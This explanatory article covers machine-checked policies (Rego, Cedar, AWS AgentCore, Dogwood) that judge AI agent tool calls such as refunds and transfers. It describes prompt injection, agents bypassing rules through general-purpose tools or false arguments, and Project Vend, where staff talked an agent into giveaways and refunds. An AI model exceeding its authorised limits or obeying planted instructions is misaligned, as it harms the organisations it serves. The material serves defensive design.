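# Policy as code for AI agents: machine-checked rules that judge each request

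## How a rule can judge a request and not only the requester

Policy as code means writing an organisation's rules in a form that a program can evaluate, so that software enforces them whenever someone attempts an action they cover. System administrators have long used it to control servers and data, and companies now apply it to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools, which are ordinary software functions that look up an order, send an email or issue a refund. Each request to run a tool is a tool call, and the values the agent fills in, such as the order number and the refund amount, are the call's arguments. The policy is the set of rules that determines whether the call may run.

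Suppose a shop lets its customer-service agent refund up to $200 without asking anyone. A customer complains about a broken laptop, and the agent calls the refund tool with an amount of $900. The agent's credentials are valid and cover the refund tool, so software that checks only who is making the request will let the refund through. To stop it, a program has to compare the amount with the limit.

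The same gap exists for reading data. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that summarises the open issues of one engineering project, using an account that can read many projects. The database allows the agent to read any of them, though the job needs only one. A person with that account would mostly open what the job needed, but an agent can read every record the account can reach, even when no attacker is involved and the agent is not disobeying anyone.

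Anthropic's experiment *Project Vend* (2025) is a well-documented case of an agent giving away money. The company let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Anthropic reported that staff talked the first version of the agent into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. For the second phase, the company added another agent to manage the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed this partly to the two agents running on the same model and sharing its blind spots. Many of the customers were colleagues trying to trick the shop, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary trade. Still, a few lines of code could have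 set a fixed ceiling on refunds that customers could not have talked either agent into exceeding.

### The path of a tool call

A language model only produces text. In a tool call, that text names a function and lists its arguments in a fixed format. Ordinary software around the model reads the text and runs the function. A policy acts after the model produces the text and before the software runs the function.

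1. The model writes the request: issue a refund on order 5512 for $900.
2. The enforcement point, a piece of software outside the model, intercepts the request before anything runs. It attaches facts that the model did not write, such as which agent is calling and which customer it is serving.
3. The enforcement point passes all this to the policy engine, the program that evaluates a call against the policy. The engine looks up whatever else the rules require, for instance the order record, and returns a decision.
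4. The enforcement point carries out the decision. It runs the tool, or it returns a refusal that the model can read and respond to. Many systems have a third outcome, in which the call waits until a person approves it.
5. The tool's result goes back to the model and becomes part of the text from which the model writes its next request.

Most of these parts predate AI agents. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates the component that enforces a decision from the one that computes it. A third component fetches the facts needed for the decision. This separation lets an organisation run one engine, with one set of rules, behind many applications.

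It is easier to write "never refund more than $200" into the agent's instructions, but then the model has to interpret the customer's messages and enforce the limit on itself at the same time. Anything that misleads it on the first task can mislead it on the second. In prompt injection, an attacker does this deliberately by planting text in material the agent will read, such as an email or a product review, to redirect what the agent does. Millstone and colleagues argue that a successful injection can alter the guard meant to stop it. An outside check doesn't have this weakness because it compares the requested amount with $200, and a $900 refund exceeds that limit whether the cause was an attack, a mistake or misplaced sympathy.

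Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda tested agents on mock versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They ran 3,621 trials with four models, including 20 adversarial tasks in which the attack adapted to the agent's replies. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, agents with only instructions failed in 57.6% of trials, while agents behind the enforcement point failed in 0.2%.

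That gap is probably due in part to the definition of failure. An instruction can't stop the model from receiving a secret contained in a record, whereas the Redpanda system removes fields from results before they reach the model. The share of trials in which the agent did the requested work also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Agents had presumably done some of the lost work by breaking the rules, because the share of trials that were both useful and safe rose by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). Four final answers still correctly reconstructed a protected value that had never entered the model's context. The engineers tested a simplified version of their own company's system and did not evaluate human approvals or rules about sequences of calls.

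### When no rule matches, or the engine breaks

A rule can't stop a call that bypasses the enforcement point. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. They were also wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. For the refund agent, this means the engine must check the $900 request even if it allowed a $50 refund a minute earlier.

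When agents bypass a rule, they usually do it through a general-purpose tool. A shop may put a rule on its refund function but also give the agent a tool that can send any web request, including one straight to the payment provider. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals*, part of the documentation for a software kit for building agents, recommends translating such a request back into the action it would perform, applying the same rule to that action, and refusing any request the software cannot translate cleanly.

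A second principle from Saltzer and Schroeder, default deny, covers calls that nobody thought of. The engine refuses a call unless some rule allows it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants permission tends to block something that should have been allowed, and somebody complains. When a rule that forbids something is wrong, it tends to let the thing through, which may never be noticed in normal use.

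Current agent software doesn't always deny by default. In the AI SDK integration, a call that matches no rule runs unless the policy's author has added a line to deny it. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, also sets the default action to "allow". The reason is probably convenience, because an agent under default deny can do nothing until someone has written a permission for each thing it needs. Every omission produces a false block, the refusal of a call the organisation would have wanted. The AI SDK documentation warns that the first version of a policy almost always denies things its author did not mean to deny. It therefore recommends a trial period in which the engine records its decisions without enforcing them.

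Microsoft's draft shows how much the default can matter. Suppose the shop writes its limit as a prohibition that denies a refund when `amount` is greater than 200, and a developer later renames the argument to `refund_amount`. In the draft, a condition that refers to a missing field counts as false and must not raise an error. The prohibition therefore stops matching, no other rule applies, and the default allows the $900 refund. If the shop had written the same limit as a permission under default deny, the renaming would have blocked every refund, and the support desk would have learned of the problem within an hour.

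The engine itself can also fail, because a server is down or a policy file is corrupt. A system fails closed if it then refuses calls, and fails open if it lets them run. The AI SDK integration fails closed. Microsoft's draft is harder to classify because two clauses treat engine failures differently. One requires the engine to deny whenever it hits an unexpected exception, such as trouble communicating with an outside policy engine. The other has the evaluator skip any outside engine that returns an error and apply the default action if they all return errors. Under this second clause, the system fails open if the default is left at "allow" and fails closed if the organisation sets it to "deny".

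Failing closed means that an outage stops all the agent's work. Saltzer and Schroeder counted denial of use as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside leaking information and altering it. The choice seems easy for refunds, because a customer who waits an hour for $50 suffers little and a wrong $900 payment is hard to get back. It would be harder for an agent that calls out emergency repairs.

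### From roles to attributes

Hu and colleagues trace how access rules came to consider more than a person's name. Early systems kept a list for each file of the people who could open it. Role-based access control replaced the names with jobs. An administrator gives each role a set of privileges and assigns people to roles, so a manager can open files that an analyst can't. This is far easier to run centrally, but it handles conditions badly. If access to medical records depends on recent privacy training and on where the person is, the administrator has to create a role for each combination. Hu and colleagues call this "role explosion". A shop that tried to handle refunds this way would need one role for agents who can refund $50, another for $200, and more for each product line with its own return period.

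Attribute-based access control evaluates the conditions directly when a request is made. An attribute is a named value, such as "department: cardiology". The engine checks the attributes of the requester and the object, along with environmental conditions such as the time, against the relevant rules. Lists of names and roles are special cases in which a rule uses only one attribute.

The guide's definition does not fit the refund case well. The refund amount belongs to the operation, but Hu and colleagues, who mostly discuss people opening documents and records, specify that operations such as "read" or "edit" have no attributes of their own. Millstone and colleagues account for the amount by defining the input to each decision as κ = (A, a, o, x, h), where A is the agent, a the action, o the resource, x the complete set of arguments and h any trusted outside state. Below, "context" means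 everything in such an input except the caller's identity.

Languages for writing rules of this kind go back to the Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) from the standards body OASIS. Route Fifty (2013), a news site for US state and local government, dates the first outline of attribute-based control to XACML in 2003. XACML let rules refer to attributes of the action. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* traces the phrase "as code" to infrastructure as code, in which engineers describe how a server should be set up in a text file, keep the file under version control and let software apply it. Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine, and its language Rego apply the same practices to access rules, so a team can review a change to a rule, test it and publish it without touching the application. Cedar is another such language.

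Here is the refund rule in Rego, first as a role check:

```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool.name == "issue_refund"
    input.runtimeContext.role == "service_agent"
}
```

Every line between the braces must hold for the engine to allow the call. The $900 refund passes, because neither line mentions money. The version below replaces it with a check on arguments and context:

```rego
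default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool.name == "issue_refund"
    input.runtimeContext.role == "service_agent"
    order := data.orders[input.args.order_id]
    order.customer_id == input.runtimeContext.customer_id
    input.args.amount > 0
    input.args.amount <= 200
    input.args.amount <= order.paid - order.refunded
    time.now_ns() <= order.refund_deadline_ns
}
```

The rule still checks the role, as one condition among several. It then fetches the order, confirms that it belongs to the customer in the conversation, and checks the amount against both the limit and what the customer paid minus any earlier refunds. The last line checks the return period. A $900 request now fails at the `<= 200` line, and a $150 request on another customer's order fails at the line that checks the customer. If the order doesn't exist, the lookup returns nothing, the rule does not hold, and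 the default refuses the call.

### The facts a rule can use, and where they come from

The second rule draws on four kinds of fact. Other rules need two more.

| Kind of fact | In the refund case | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Which agent is calling, and for which customer | The platform that runs the agent |
| Arguments | Order 5512, $900 | The model |
| Stored records | Price paid, earlier refunds on the order | The shop's database |
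| Time | Whether the return period is still open | The clock of the machine that runs the engine |
| History | Two refunds already made in this conversation | A log of earlier calls |
| Provenance | The amount came from a customer's email | Software that tracks data through the agent's run |

The model supplies only the arguments, and an attacker who can steer the model can choose them. This does no harm for the refund amount, because the refund tool will pay exactly the number that the engine checked. But an argument such as `item_damaged: true` is only a claim, so if the shop allows larger refunds for damaged goods, the rule should take that fact from a warehouse inspection record. The caller's identity should also come from outside the model. Millstone and colleagues have the platform attach it separately from the arguments, because an agent that could state its own identity could avoid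 the stricter policy that applies to it.

The Rego rule above is stateless, meaning it judges each call without any record of earlier calls. Ten refunds of $150 on ten different orders would each pass. To count them, the engine needs the run's history, which the AI SDK integration supplies by sending the run's earlier messages and tool calls with each request.

Provenance is the record of which earlier messages and data may have influenced a call. A rule can use it to distinguish an amount the agent read in the shop's price list from one it read in a stranger's email. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an older system with a similar idea, ADEPT, which tracked the secrecy level of all the data used to create a file and gave the new file the highest of those levels. They considered such mechanisms rare and incomplete at the time.

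Some rules do not refer to any field in the input. As a rule of thumb, the AI SDK documentation recommends policy code for a rule if its author can point to an input field and write an exact check on it. "Refund at most $200" passes that test, but "do not use bad language" does not. For rules like the second, some organisations ask a language model, called a model judge, whether a proposed call complies. Even rules about plain facts can be hard to turn into code, because people wrote them for other people. Hu and colleagues warn that policies in ordinary language may be ambiguous and therefore hard to encode.

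### Two test environments

Much of the evidence on agents and rules comes from two sets of simulated tasks. In one, tau2-bench, agents serve customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Each agent receives a written policy and tools, some that only read the company's database and some that change it. A second language model plays the customer, as in several recent tests of this type (*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, 2026). *MUA-RL* (2025) reports 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tasks into those in which the agent has to make a correct change and those in which it has to refuse because the request breaks the policy. In the telecom tasks, only the customer can take some of the necessary steps, so the agent has to talk the customer through them.

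Grading relies on the state of the database at the end of the conversation. *PolicyGuide* also requires certain statements about the conversation to hold, while *MAD-OPD* (2026) describes the official scorer as checking only for an exact database match. The latest release corrects more than 75 airline and retail tasks, so scores from different papers are not strictly comparable. Grading only the final state also passes an agent that skips a required identity check but happens to reach the right result.

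Many papers report results on these tasks as pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Suppose a test has two tasks. One agent always succeeds at the first and succeeds half the time at the second, so its pass^1 is the average, 75%. Its pass^4 is the average of 1 and 0.5⁴, or about 53%. Another agent succeeds 75% of the time at each task, so it has the same pass^1, but its pass^4 is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. A company that handles the same kind of refund thousands of times would want to know which agent it had. To estimate pass^k for a task from n runs with c successes, researchers divide the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With three successes in four runs and k = 2, the estimate is 3/6, or 50%.

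*τ²-Bench* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, tested models that newer ones have long since overtaken, but its scores illustrate how the measure works. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a pass^1 of 74% on retail tasks, 56% on airline tasks and 34% on telecom tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49% on telecom tasks at a single attempt, about the same as on airline tasks, but its telecom score fell faster than its airline score as k rose.

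The customers in tau2-bench may ask for things the policy forbids, but the data contains no planted instructions. AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, tests agents against such instructions in simulated settings such as an office email account and a bank. A user might ask the agent to pay a bill, and the file containing the bill also contains an attacker's instruction to send money to another account. AgentDojo records separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal. This rate means little without the results on user tasks, since an engine that refused every call would bring it to zero but also stop the agent from paying the bill.

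## Refund and discount limits written in Cedar

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells companies a ready-made enforcement point and policy engine for their agents. AWS fully released the product on 3 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An agent on AgentCore reaches its tools through a gateway, which checks each call against rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for access decisions. Once a company attaches a policy engine to the gateway, the gateway denies any call that no rule permits.

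### How Cedar reaches a decision

A Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource and the context. In AgentCore the principal is the user or service that the call's credentials identify, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway. The context holds the call's arguments and the current time.

A rule begins with `permit` or `forbid`, followed by parentheses that state which principals, actions and resources it covers. Conditions come next. The rule applies only if everything under `when` is true and everything under `unless` is false.

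AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* illustrates this with a shop that gives bulk discounts to its best customers. Slightly shortened, the rule is:

```cedar
permit (principal is OAuthUser, action == Action::"ApplyBulkDiscount", resource)
when   { context.input.orderQuantity >= 50 }
when   { principal.hasTag("customer_tier") &&
         principal.getTag("customer_tier") == "Platinum" }
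unless { context.input.productTypes.containsAny(["seasonal_specials", "limited_edition"]) };
```

A tag is a fact about the customer that the gateway reads from a signed login token. The fields under `context.input` are the arguments the model wrote.

Suppose a platinum customer wants the discount on 60 desk lamps. The agent calls the discount tool, so the action matches. The quantity is at least 50, the token contains a tier, and that tier is Platinum. The engine then compares the order's product types, here only `desk_lamps`, with the two excluded ones. They don't overlap, so the `unless` condition is false, the rule applies, and the gateway runs the tool.

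Now the same customer adds a box of Christmas candles, which the shop classes as a seasonal special. `containsAny` needs only one match, so the `unless` condition becomes true and the rule no longer applies. No other rule allows the call, so the gateway refuses it, and the customer loses the discount on the lamps too. The shop may not have wanted that. AWS paraphrases the rule as allowing bulk discounts "except for limited edition or seasonal special products", and a reader could take that to mean only the candles stay at full price.

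A gold customer's order for 500 lamps fails the tier check. If the token had no tier, `hasTag` would return false and the engine would stop before trying to read the missing tag.

The candle order fails only because nothing else allows it. If a colleague later wrote a second `permit` for a Christmas promotion that used the same tool, the order could go through, because an `unless` clause narrows only the rule that contains it. A shop that wants an exclusion to hold whatever anyone adds later should write it as a `forbid`. The engine combines the rules as follows:

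1. If any `forbid` applies, it refuses the call.
2. Otherwise, if any `permit` applies, it allows the call.
3. If neither applies, it refuses the call.

An `unless` clause on a `forbid` lifts that one prohibition when its condition is true. As AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* stresses, it never grants permission, so the call still needs a matching `permit`.

The order of the rules doesn't matter, because the outcome depends only on whether any `forbid` applies and whether any `permit` does. AWS used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's decision procedure has this property, that it denies requests by default, and that `forbid` overrides `permit`.

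Cedar skips a rule that causes an error, such as one that tries to read an argument the call lacks. Cedar's documentation defends this on the grounds that an application that works well with 100 rules would otherwise suddenly refuse everything because the 101st was broken. Skipping a broken `permit` can only lead to more refusals, but skipping a broken `forbid` may let a call through, as happened with the renamed refund argument under Microsoft's draft. The engine reports which rules failed, so an application can still refuse the call.

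### What the gateway learns from tool descriptions

AgentCore prevents many such errors by checking rules against a schema, a list of the names and types that a rule may use. The gateway generates this schema automatically from its tools' descriptions, which are written in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that agents use to discover and call tools. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action and each argument becomes a typed field, such as `Long` for a whole number or `String` for text. If someone writes a rule about `refund_amount` when the tool's argument is named `amount`, the check rejects the rule before it takes effect.

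The schema specifies types but not units. A rule that tests `amount < 500` sets a limit of $500 if the tool counts in dollars and $5 if it counts in cents.

The gateway also uses the rules to decide which tools an agent can see. When the agent requests the list of tools, the engine evaluates the rules with the arguments left blank, a technique called partial evaluation, and the gateway leaves out any tool it would always refuse. For a gold customer, the tier makes the discount rule false at any quantity, so the gateway can leave out the discount tool if no other rule allows the discount. For a platinum customer, the result depends on the quantity, so the tool stays on the list.

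A model could guess a hidden tool's name or find it in an old document, so AWS slightly overstates the protection when it argues that a model can't attempt to call a hidden tool. Millstone and colleagues warn that a hidden tool still needs a check if the agent can call it. AgentCore keeps that check, so hiding tools is an additional measure. Its main benefit may be that a model picks the wrong tool less often from a shorter list.

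### Why a solver can check the rules

Cedar has no loops, and its rules can't store or change anything. Each rule is therefore a finite combination of tests on fields whose types the schema defines. Software can translate a rule into a logical formula and pass it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

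Cedar has no loops or state. Loops could make the number of tests depend on the input, and no general method can predict what a program with unrestricted loops will do. State would make the answer depend on everything that had happened earlier as well as on the request. Without either, the translation used by the solver is sound, complete and decidable, according to *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language. Sound means that any property the solver proves holds, complete means that any counterexample is real, and decidable means that a procedure exists that always reaches an answer.

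A solver covers more than testing does because it reasons about all possible requests at once, not just the ones a tester tries. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes using a solver to check whether two sets of rules are equivalent. The solver looks for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. If it proves that no such request exists, the sets are equivalent. A team can use the same comparison to review a change to its rules.

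AWS gives three examples of mistakes that this analysis finds. In one, a rule permits refunds of up to $1,000 when the customer's tier is Gold *and* the tier is Platinum. The rule's author meant "or". The solver proves that no request can meet both conditions, because a tier has only one value. If this were the shop's only refund rule, the gateway would refuse every refund.

The opposite mistake, a rule that allows every discount request, could go unnoticed for months. A rule permits the bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100, the quantity is below 100, or the customer is platinum. Every quantity meets one of the first two conditions, so a customer buying a single lamp gets the bulk discount. This time the solver looks for a discount request that the rule does not allow and again finds none.

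The last example involves two rules that each look reasonable alone. A `permit` allows refunds below $100 for gold customers. A `forbid` blocks refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Write *t* for the tier and *a* for the amount, with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". The gateway then allows a refund only if

(*t* = Gold ∧ *a* < 100) ∧ ¬(*t* ∈ {Gold, Platinum} ∧ *a* < 500)

The first bracket requires a gold customer and an amount below 100. Any such request also meets both conditions in the second bracket, since an amount below 100 is also below 500. The ¬ then makes the formula false, so the `permit` never has any effect. If a gold customer requests an $80 refund, both the `permit` and the `forbid` apply, and the `forbid` overrides the `permit`. At $300, only the `forbid` applies. At $600, neither applies, and Cedar refuses the call by default.

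The solver can't determine which of the two rules is wrong, so somebody who knows the business has to decide. Whoever wrote the `forbid` may have typed "less than" instead of "greater than", or the shop may have suspended small refunds and forgotten to delete the old permission.

AgentCore applies these checks to a new rule together with all the rules already in the engine. By default, validation is strict, and AgentCore rejects the new rule if the analysis finds anything. AWS's *Policy create and update* also describes a setting that ignores all findings and leaves only the schema check. Some teams will probably need that setting. For example, AWS's tutorial *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* begins with a rule that permits every logged-in user to call every tool, then adds prohibitions. A check for overly permissive rules should flag that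 first rule. This approach also loses most of the benefit of default deny, because any tool that nobody thought to forbid will run.

A rule can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. The AWS guide to Cedar describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but the rule beneath tests `amount < 500`, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The checks would miss this error because the rule is neither empty nor always true, and it conflicts with no other rule.

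### From an English sentence to a rule

Administrators can write AgentCore rules in natural language without learning Cedar. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives this example: allow the principal with username "refund-agent" to process refunds when the amount is less than $500. A language model translates the sentence into Cedar. The schema check then confirms that the tool and its arguments exist, and the solver looks for empty rules and rules that allow or refuse everything. Any error is sent back to guide a correction.

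AWS advises against wording such as "when the amount is reasonable", which gives the model no figure to compare the amount with, and "A or B and C", which can be read two ways.

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a newer version of the service that accepts a whole document and writes rules in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also refer to earlier calls. The service first splits the document into single rules and sets aside those it can't enforce. AWS's examples include an instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest, which names no action or condition, and one to redact Social Security numbers from a note before storing it, which the engine can't do because it can only permit or refuse a call, not edit it. A ban on wire transfers at weekends and on federal holidays can't be enforced either, because the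 language has no calendar. Setting these aside early keeps the model from producing a rule that passes the checks but enforces the wrong thing. The service returns each finished rule next to the sentence it came from, and AWS tells customers to compare the two, because validation can't confirm that the rule matches what the author meant.

AWS reports that feedback from the checks "significantly improves" accuracy but gives no figure. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) of Stevens Institute of Technology tested models on similar tasks, giving them 375 sets of requirements, each with a schema, and one attempt at writing each policy. A solver then checked that each policy allowed everything it had to allow and nothing beyond a set limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 98% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in all of them, but only 34% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 31% of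 Claude Opus 5's passed every check.

In one requirement that Zhou and colleagues used, a company lets its finance managers make payments only in business hours, and the invoice must have approval unless the manager is on the company's network. A capable model can make the natural mistake of giving the network exception its own `permit` without the business-hours condition, which lets a manager on the network issue a payment at midnight. AgentCore's general checks would probably pass this policy, since both rules can apply, neither allows everything, and two permissions can't conflict.

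Those scores understate how well models would write a one-line refund limit, because the scenarios deliberately combine thresholds, exceptions and separated duties, and the models got no feedback from a solver. A company's actual refund manual, though, is probably closer to the scenarios than to a one-line limit. Training helped a small open model, which reached 47% after Zhou and colleagues trained it on verified policies and then on its own failed attempts, although the test cases came from the same templates as the training data.

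A more promising approach is to settle what the requirements mean before writing the policy. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves each requirement as a small separate condition. Software uses the approved conditions to calculate what the policy must allow and refuse. A model then writes the policy, and the solver sends back any mismatch for repair. In 200 cases with a known correct policy, this method produced an exactly equivalent policy in 178, compared with 132 when the same model translated the text directly.

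This relies heavily on the reviewer. In the running example used by Vatsa and colleagues, band members may download the tracks of a musician's new album. A rule that tests whether a user has the role "band member" looks right but admits the members of every band. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later step can catch this, because all the later checks use the same vocabulary, so somebody has to notice it while reading.

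### When the agent supplies the facts

Even a rule that matches its author's intent exactly can allow the wrong call. The discount rule takes the customer's tier from the signed token, and AWS points out that the model can neither hallucinate nor manipulate the tier. The quantity and product types come from the model. As AWS notes, Cedar restricts these arguments to allowed values, but the model can still supply an allowed value that is false.

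As with the refund amount, a false quantity does no harm if the tool acts on the number that the engine checked. If the agent claims 50 lamps, the customer receives 50 and is billed for 50. But if the tool discounts a basket stored elsewhere, the agent can claim 50 lamps when the basket holds five. It can also leave `limited_edition` off the list of product types.

In the clearest example, from AWS, a `permit` policy allows refunds below $500, and a `forbid` policy blocks a refund if more than 90 days have passed since the order date. The service supplies the current time for this check, but the agent passes the order date as an argument.

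Suppose a customer bought a coffee machine on 10 March and asks for a $300 refund on 5 December. Ninety days after the purchase was 8 June, so the `forbid` applies and the gateway refuses. But if the customer says the machine arrived "a couple of weeks ago", the agent might enter 20 November as the purchase date. Ninety days after that is 18 February, so the `forbid` doesn't apply and the gateway pays out $300. A wrong date from an injected instruction or a misread order page would have the same effect. This example is based on the text of the rule, not on a reported incident.

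Cedar's analysis can prove that the gateway refuses a refund whenever the *stated* order date is more than 90 days old. It can't detect that a stated date is wrong, because the solver treats the date as an unknown that can take any value. AWS says the rule denies any refund issued more than 90 days after the order date, which is true only if the agent reports the date correctly.

The shop can fix this by taking the purchase date from its own records. Cedar can't look anything up while it evaluates a call, and AgentCore's schema has no place for an order record, since the only resource is the gateway. But AgentCore lets a company run its own code before the gateway evaluates the Cedar rules. This code, which AWS's *Types of interceptors* calls a request interceptor, can rewrite the call. For refunds, the interceptor would use the order number to look up the purchase date in the database and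 overwrite any date the agent had written.

The agent also supplies the order number, and it could name a more recent order. The interceptor should also confirm that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation, and the refund tool should issue the refund against that same order.

It is safer to put the date test in the permission than in a separate prohibition:

```cedar
permit (principal is OAuthUser, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
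when { context.input has orderDate &&
       context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) >= context.system.now &&
       context.input.refundAmount < 500 };
```

If the lookup fails and the interceptor removes the agent's date, this rule doesn't apply and the gateway refuses the refund. If the rule were a `forbid`, a missing date would leave the refund unblocked.

AWS's interceptor tutorial has this weakness. Its example is an insurance company that wants to keep employees in the European Union from opening individual claims. The interceptor looks up each user's region in a table and adds it to the call's arguments, and a `forbid` blocks the call if the region is "EU". If the user isn't in the table, the interceptor writes "UNKNOWN". No `forbid` covers that value, and the tutorial's first rule permits every tool, so the gateway's regional rule would not stop an employee in Paris who was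 missing from the table. Separate database controls would still limit which rows that employee could see. A `permit` that listed the acceptable regions would have refused the call.

Interceptors also have drawbacks. AWS says Cedar evaluates in under a millisecond, but an interceptor adds the time needed to start and run a separate function, and changing it means deploying code again. It can also make auditing harder. The proposal for Cedar's *datetime extension*, which adds dates to the language, warned against having applications pass in ready-made answers such as `isWorkingHours`, because that moves the logic out of the policy and into code that the policy's readers don't see. An interceptor that passed in `refundable: true` would have the same problem. If it passes in only the order date, the 90-day limit stays in the rule, where an auditor can read it and a solver can check it.

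## Spending caps and required steps across several calls

The refund and discount rules above judge each call alone, but many rules depend on what came earlier. A bank may want a manager's approval before an agent sells shares, or a limit on the total the agent transfers in a day. A law firm may want to ban outside email once the agent has opened a confidential file. A call that breaks such a rule can look harmless on its own.

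AWS released Dogwood as open source in August 2026 to cover rules that span several calls. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and `forbid` still overrides `permit`. Dogwood adds a `when temporal` clause, whose conditions refer to a log of the agent's earlier calls. The interpreter checks the condition against the log and adds the result to the request's context, and Cedar then decides as usual.

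### Conditions on the event log

AgentCore can log three kinds of event for a tool call. It logs a `request` when the gateway authorises the call, a `response` when the tool returns successfully, and an `error` when the gateway refuses the call or the tool fails. A response also contains the tool's output. This rule, adapted from AWS's *Temporal policies*, allows a sale of shares only after an approval:

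```
permit (principal, action == Action::"SellShares", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"ApproveSale"::response{
    output.approved: true,
    input.shares: context.input.shares,
    input.stock:  context.input.stock,
    eventResource: resource }
};
```

`formerly within 1h` is true if the log contains a matching event from the past hour. The lines in the inner braces define a match as an approval for the same stock and number of shares, where the approval tool returned `approved: true`. If a manager approves the sale of 100 shares at 10:00, the agent can sell 100 at 10:30, but not 1,000 at 10:30 or 100 at 11:01.

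Dogwood has three other operators for common cases. `count_within` counts how many times something happened in a period, `count_distinct_within` counts how many different values occurred, and `sum_within` keeps a running total. A bank could use them to limit how many transfers an agent makes in an hour, how many different accounts receive money, and how much money leaves in total.

The law firm needs only `formerly`. It can write a `forbid` rule that blocks the email tool if the agent has opened a confidential file in the past 24 hours, the longest period AgentCore supports. This also blocks unrelated emails, such as one about lunch. Rules based on provenance can distinguish those from emails that draw on the file.

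### The logic beneath the operators

The four operators are shorthand for formulas in metric first-order temporal logic. In a temporal logic, a formula is true or false at each position in a sequence of events. "Metric" means formulas can include time limits, and "first-order" means they can use variables, such as an amount or an account number, to compare events.

The basic operator for looking back is `since`. Number the events in the log, and let *i* be the current request and *t* the time of an event. Then "φ since ψ, within *w*" is true at *i* if there is an event *j*, no later than *i*, such that

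- ψ is true at *j*,
- *tᵢ* − *tⱼ* ≤ *w*, and
- φ is true at every event after *j*, up to and including *i*.

`formerly` is the special case in which φ is always true, so that only the earlier event matters.

As written, the rule for selling shares lets the agent sell 100 shares repeatedly on one approval, so it needs the full version. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to make an approval valid for one use. Its example rule allows a transfer if no transfer has completed since an approval in the past hour. If the approval arrives at 10:00 and a transfer completes at 10:05, the rule blocks a second transfer at 10:06 because the log contains a completed transfer after the approval.

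### Three transfers at once

Agents often make several calls at once, and a rule that works when calls come one at a time can then fail. InfoQ recounts an AWS example in which an agent with a $5,000 cap requests three $2,000 transfers together. All three requests reach the engine before any transfer has finished.

Suppose the rule adds up only responses, meaning completed transfers. The engine finds none in the log when it judges each of the three requests, so it allows them all, and $6,000 leaves the account. Adding the current request's amount to the completed total wouldn't help, because each total would still be only $2,000.

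If the rule adds up requests instead, the total includes transfers that are still under way, as well as the one the engine is judging:

| Request | Completed transfers in the log | Decision if the rule sums responses | Requests in the log, with this one | Decision if the rule sums requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
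| Third $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Refuse |

Here is the safe version, adapted from a budget rule in AWS's documentation, with the sum written out in the underlying logic:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum usd for (usd: Long), (pos: Timepoint). where
      (formerly within 24h (Action::"transfer_funds"::request{
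         input.amount: usd, eventResource: resource } && tp(pos)))) == spent
    && spent > 5000
};
```

The rule collects the amount and log position of every transfer request in the past day, adds up the amounts, and applies if the total exceeds 5,000. Including the position `pos` presumably keeps two $2,000 transfers from counting as one. Replacing `request` with `response` would produce the unsafe version, and a tester who sent the transfers one at a time might not notice the difference.

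Summing requests can also block transfers that should be allowed. If the gateway allows a transfer but the receiving bank rejects it, the request still counts towards the cap even though no money moved.

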